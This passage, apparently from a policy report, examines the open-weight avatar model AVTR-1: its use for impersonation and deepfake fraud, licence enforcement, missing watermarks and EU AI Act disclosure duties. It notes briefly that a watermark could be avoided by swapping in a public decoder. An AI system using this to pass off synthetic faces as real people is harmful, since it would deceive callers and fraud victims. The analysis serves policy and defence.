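Researchers can control the model's inputs and read its motion output directly, which isn't possible with a video feed. The listening tests proposed above depend on this access.

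Running AVTR-1 locally can also keep the picture and sound private, which might matter to a clinic or a law firm. But both supplied voice-agent adapters send the user's speech to an outside company, so either one would need to write an adapter for a voice agent that runs on its own computers.

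## Impersonation, consent and disclosure

Anyone with a suitable gaming graphics card can download AVTR-1 and give it a photo of somebody else. The older looped-video method needed footage of the person sitting silently, which a stranger would struggle to get. A clear, front-facing photo is much easier to find, since many people have one on a company website or social media profile.

The person in an avatar's source photo may not have agreed to appear, and callers may not know that they are talking to an AI. Solving the first problem doesn't solve the second, since callers can still mistake the avatar for a person even if the actor in the photo signed a consent form. Avaturn's licence deals mainly with consent, while the EU's AI Act deals mainly with telling callers that they are talking to an AI.

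### What an impersonator would still need

AVTR-1 supplies only the face, so someone impersonating a victim's brother would also need a convincing copy of the brother's voice and something plausible to say.

OpenAI and Cartesia could cut off a customer they caught misusing their voice agents, but this isn't a dependable safeguard because anyone can write an adapter for a different agent.

The avatar's still body and slow replies might also reveal that it isn't a real person, but a caller could blame both on a bad connection. In the Tavus study, 48% of participants mistook a different company's avatar for a real person. Nobody has published a similar test of AVTR-1.

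### What the licence forbids

On the model card, Kravtsov and colleagues rule out generating the likeness of any identifiable person without that person's "explicit, informed consent". They also summarise Attachment A of the Community License, which prohibits these uses "among other things":

- non-consensual deepfakes and impersonation
- content intended to harm or harass
- exploitation of minors
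- automated decisions that affect someone's legal rights
- military, warfare or weapons applications.

The card makes users and deployers responsible for getting consent, though Avaturn doesn't ask for proof of it. They are also responsible for following local laws on privacy, biometric data and the commercial use of a person's image.

None of the prohibitions listed on the card requires a developer to tell callers that the avatar is an AI. A bank could give one of Avaturn's default portraits a name and a job title and let customers assume they are talking to an employee. That might be illegal, but it doesn't clearly break any of the card's rules.

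### No documented technical safeguard

Neither the model card nor the September report documents a watermark, provenance data (attached information about a video's origin) or a consent check. The face detector that Kravtsov and colleagues describe finds a face in the portrait but doesn't check whose it is.

Avaturn could add a watermark as an extra step, but anyone able to edit the code could delete that step. A watermark is normally harder to remove if the decoder is trained to put it in every frame, but AVTR-1 users could probably avoid the watermark by switching back to LivePortrait's original decoder, which is public.

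A removable watermark would still be useful. Most developers have no reason to take it out, and it would let other people's software recognise their videos.

### Why the licence is hard to enforce

Avaturn can't see who is running a downloaded copy of AVTR-1 or whose face they are using, and it can't switch the copy off. To act on a breach of the licence, it would have to hear about the video, show that AVTR-1 made it, find the person responsible and take them to court, possibly in another country. Showing that AVTR-1 made the video could be difficult without a watermark. The licence is also unlikely to deter someone who is already committing fraud.

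Hugging Face requires visitors to share their contact information and accept the Community License and an Acceptable Use Policy before they can access the precompiled engines for RTX 40-series cards. This creates a record of who agreed, but a false name would presumably work, and Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of those files. Copies also circulate outside Avaturn's page, and taking the page down would not affect copies people already have.

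A hosted service has more control because the model runs on the company's own computers. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, lets the AI-video company suspend or terminate a customer's access if it believes a violation is deliberate, repeated or a credible risk to others. A host can also demand proof of consent before it animates a new face, keep records of who used the service, and add a watermark that customers can't remove.

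EU lawmakers recognised this difference in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. In a passage about sexual images made without consent, they suggest that providers who keep control through a platform or web interface could track and report misuse. They expect a provider to respond when people get round its safeguards, in a way that depends partly on how it distributes the system, and cite open-source releases as an example.

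Avaturn could apply such controls to its own hosted version, but a customer it banned could download the weights and keep using the model. The licence is more useful against an established business, which can be located and has a reputation to protect.

### Documented fraud

In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a fraud ring that used live synthetic faces. According to Stone (2026), in *Deepfake Crypto Scams*, victims first heard from a stranger who said she had texted the wrong number. Her face on later video calls was generated by AI, and the investment platform she recommended was fake. Police said the ring took more than $46 million.

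A scam like this also works with an invented face instead of a stolen one. A consent rule can't prevent that, because there is no real person to ask for consent.

The FBI's figures for 2025 are larger but much less specific. Stone reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Investment fraud accounted for more than $632 million of the losses. The totals include faked voices and celebrity endorsements on social media, so they don't show how much people lost to live faked faces. They also leave out victims who never realised the scammer had used AI. Earlier editions of the FBI's report had no section on AI, so it's hard to say how fast the losses are growing.

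INTERPOL (2026) launched a public campaign warning about scammers who use generative AI to mimic friends, colleagues and loved ones. In *Don't be fooled by scammer deepfakes*, St. Clair (2026) wrote in June that scammers used to avoid video calls, which often gave them away, but that many now use real-time deepfakes on such calls. These warnings suggest that the method has spread, but they don't measure how far.

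No documented case appears to involve AVTR-1. Avaturn released it in May 2026, after the Hong Kong ring had ended and after the period covered by the FBI's figures. It is plausible that AVTR-1 will make fraud more common, since free software that runs on a gaming card lowers the cost of a live fake, but there is no data yet to test this. Future crime figures may not help much, because victims rarely know which software a scammer used.

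Stone advises people who get a suspicious call not to rely on visual clues. It is safer to check the request through a channel the caller doesn't control, for example by calling the person back on a number you already have.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers avatars like AVTR-1's, gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses an AI system for professional purposes.

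| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put a machine-readable mark in synthetic video and make a way of detecting it available | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

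The European Parliament and Council added the December date in their July amendments. AVTR-1 came out in May, so any marking duty Avaturn has for that release began on 2 December. The extra four months did not apply to the other two duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively.

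The Commission lists avatars among the systems that must tell people they are interacting with an AI. It would exempt a system only if an average member of its likely audience would have almost no doubt that the interaction was artificial. A realistic avatar that the general public can call wouldn't qualify.

The notice that an avatar is an AI has to come by the start of the first interaction. A spoken "This is an AI-powered assistant" would do, but a line in the terms and conditions or calling the avatar an "assistant" without mentioning AI wouldn't. One clear notice is usually enough, though an avatar that gives health advice or acts as a companion would probably need to repeat it. Any avatar should tell the truth when a user asks whether it is an AI.

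**Marking the video.** The mark is for software, so it doesn't have to be visible to viewers. The European Commission allows a possible exemption for live content that people watch immediately and that nobody records, stores or passes on. This could cover an AVTR-1 call, but only if marking isn't technically feasible and the caller knows that the picture is artificial. It couldn't cover a company that records its calls for training or a YouTuber who publishes AVTR-1 videos.

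**Labelling deepfakes.** The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and specifically mentions realistic AI-generated avatars. An invented face can therefore need a label, and so can a real face used with permission, as in the Commission's example of a synthetic chief executive who congratulates the staff. Viewers have to be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so the machine-readable mark isn't enough.

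### Avaturn or the business that uses it?

On the Commission's reading, a business that combines AVTR-1 with a voice agent and runs the result under its own name is both provider and deployer. The interview-practice company in the earlier example would have to tell users that the recruiter is an AI, mark the video unless the exemption applies, and label the face if it counts as a deepfake. If it sold the finished avatar to a university careers office, the office would be a deployer, and the company would still have the provider's duties.

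It is less certain whether Article 50 applies to Avaturn. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers who place systems on the EU market wherever they are based, so Avaturn's San Francisco address doesn't exempt it. Releasing a system under an open-source licence wouldn't exempt the provider from Article 50 either. But the European Commission distinguishes between a complete AI system and a component that somebody else builds into one, and Article 50 doesn't bind a developer who supplies only a component.

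The motion generator's weights look like a component, since they produce only lists of numbers. The full package looks much more like a system, because it includes everything except the voice agent. If a regulator agreed, Avaturn would be the provider of the download and would have needed a marking method by 2 December. Neither the model card nor the September report mentions one. Avaturn would have a weaker argument that its hosted version is only a component, because customers use it as a finished service.

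According to the European Commission's online guidance, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act does not cover someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and posts them on social media, though other laws may still apply. A person who regularly earns money this way becomes a deployer. A professional scammer would therefore have to label the fake face, but a disclosure rule can do little about people who intend to deceive.

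Researchers also have an exemption for systems they use only for science. They could use AVTR-1 to run a test like Tavus's without first telling participants that the caller was an AI, though they would still have to follow the usual ethics rules.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so a company with €5 million in turnover could be fined at most €150,000. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them.

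### The case for releasing it anyway

Avaturn forbids impersonation and supplies portraits that developers can use instead of a real person's face. Most of the uses it promotes, such as customer service, don't depend on callers mistaking the avatar for a human, so a company could put "AI" in the corner of the screen and lose very little.

Open release also helps researchers. Kravtsov and colleagues write that having all the components together lets them study generation and live delivery within one system, and outsiders can now do the same. People who build deepfake detectors need many examples of fakes, and with the weights they can make as many as they like, using any portrait and voice. Wu and colleagues tested detectors in this way on videos from eight other generators. But a detector trained on AVTR-1's output would help a caller only if the video-call software ran it.

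Withdrawing AVTR-1 now would achieve little because LivePortrait and Ditto are also public, and LivePortrait can already make a portrait copy another person's movements in real time. AVTR-1 adds listening and a connection to a voice agent, so it probably increases the risk mainly by making impersonation more convenient. That matters more for automated calls than for a scammer willing to sit in front of a camera.
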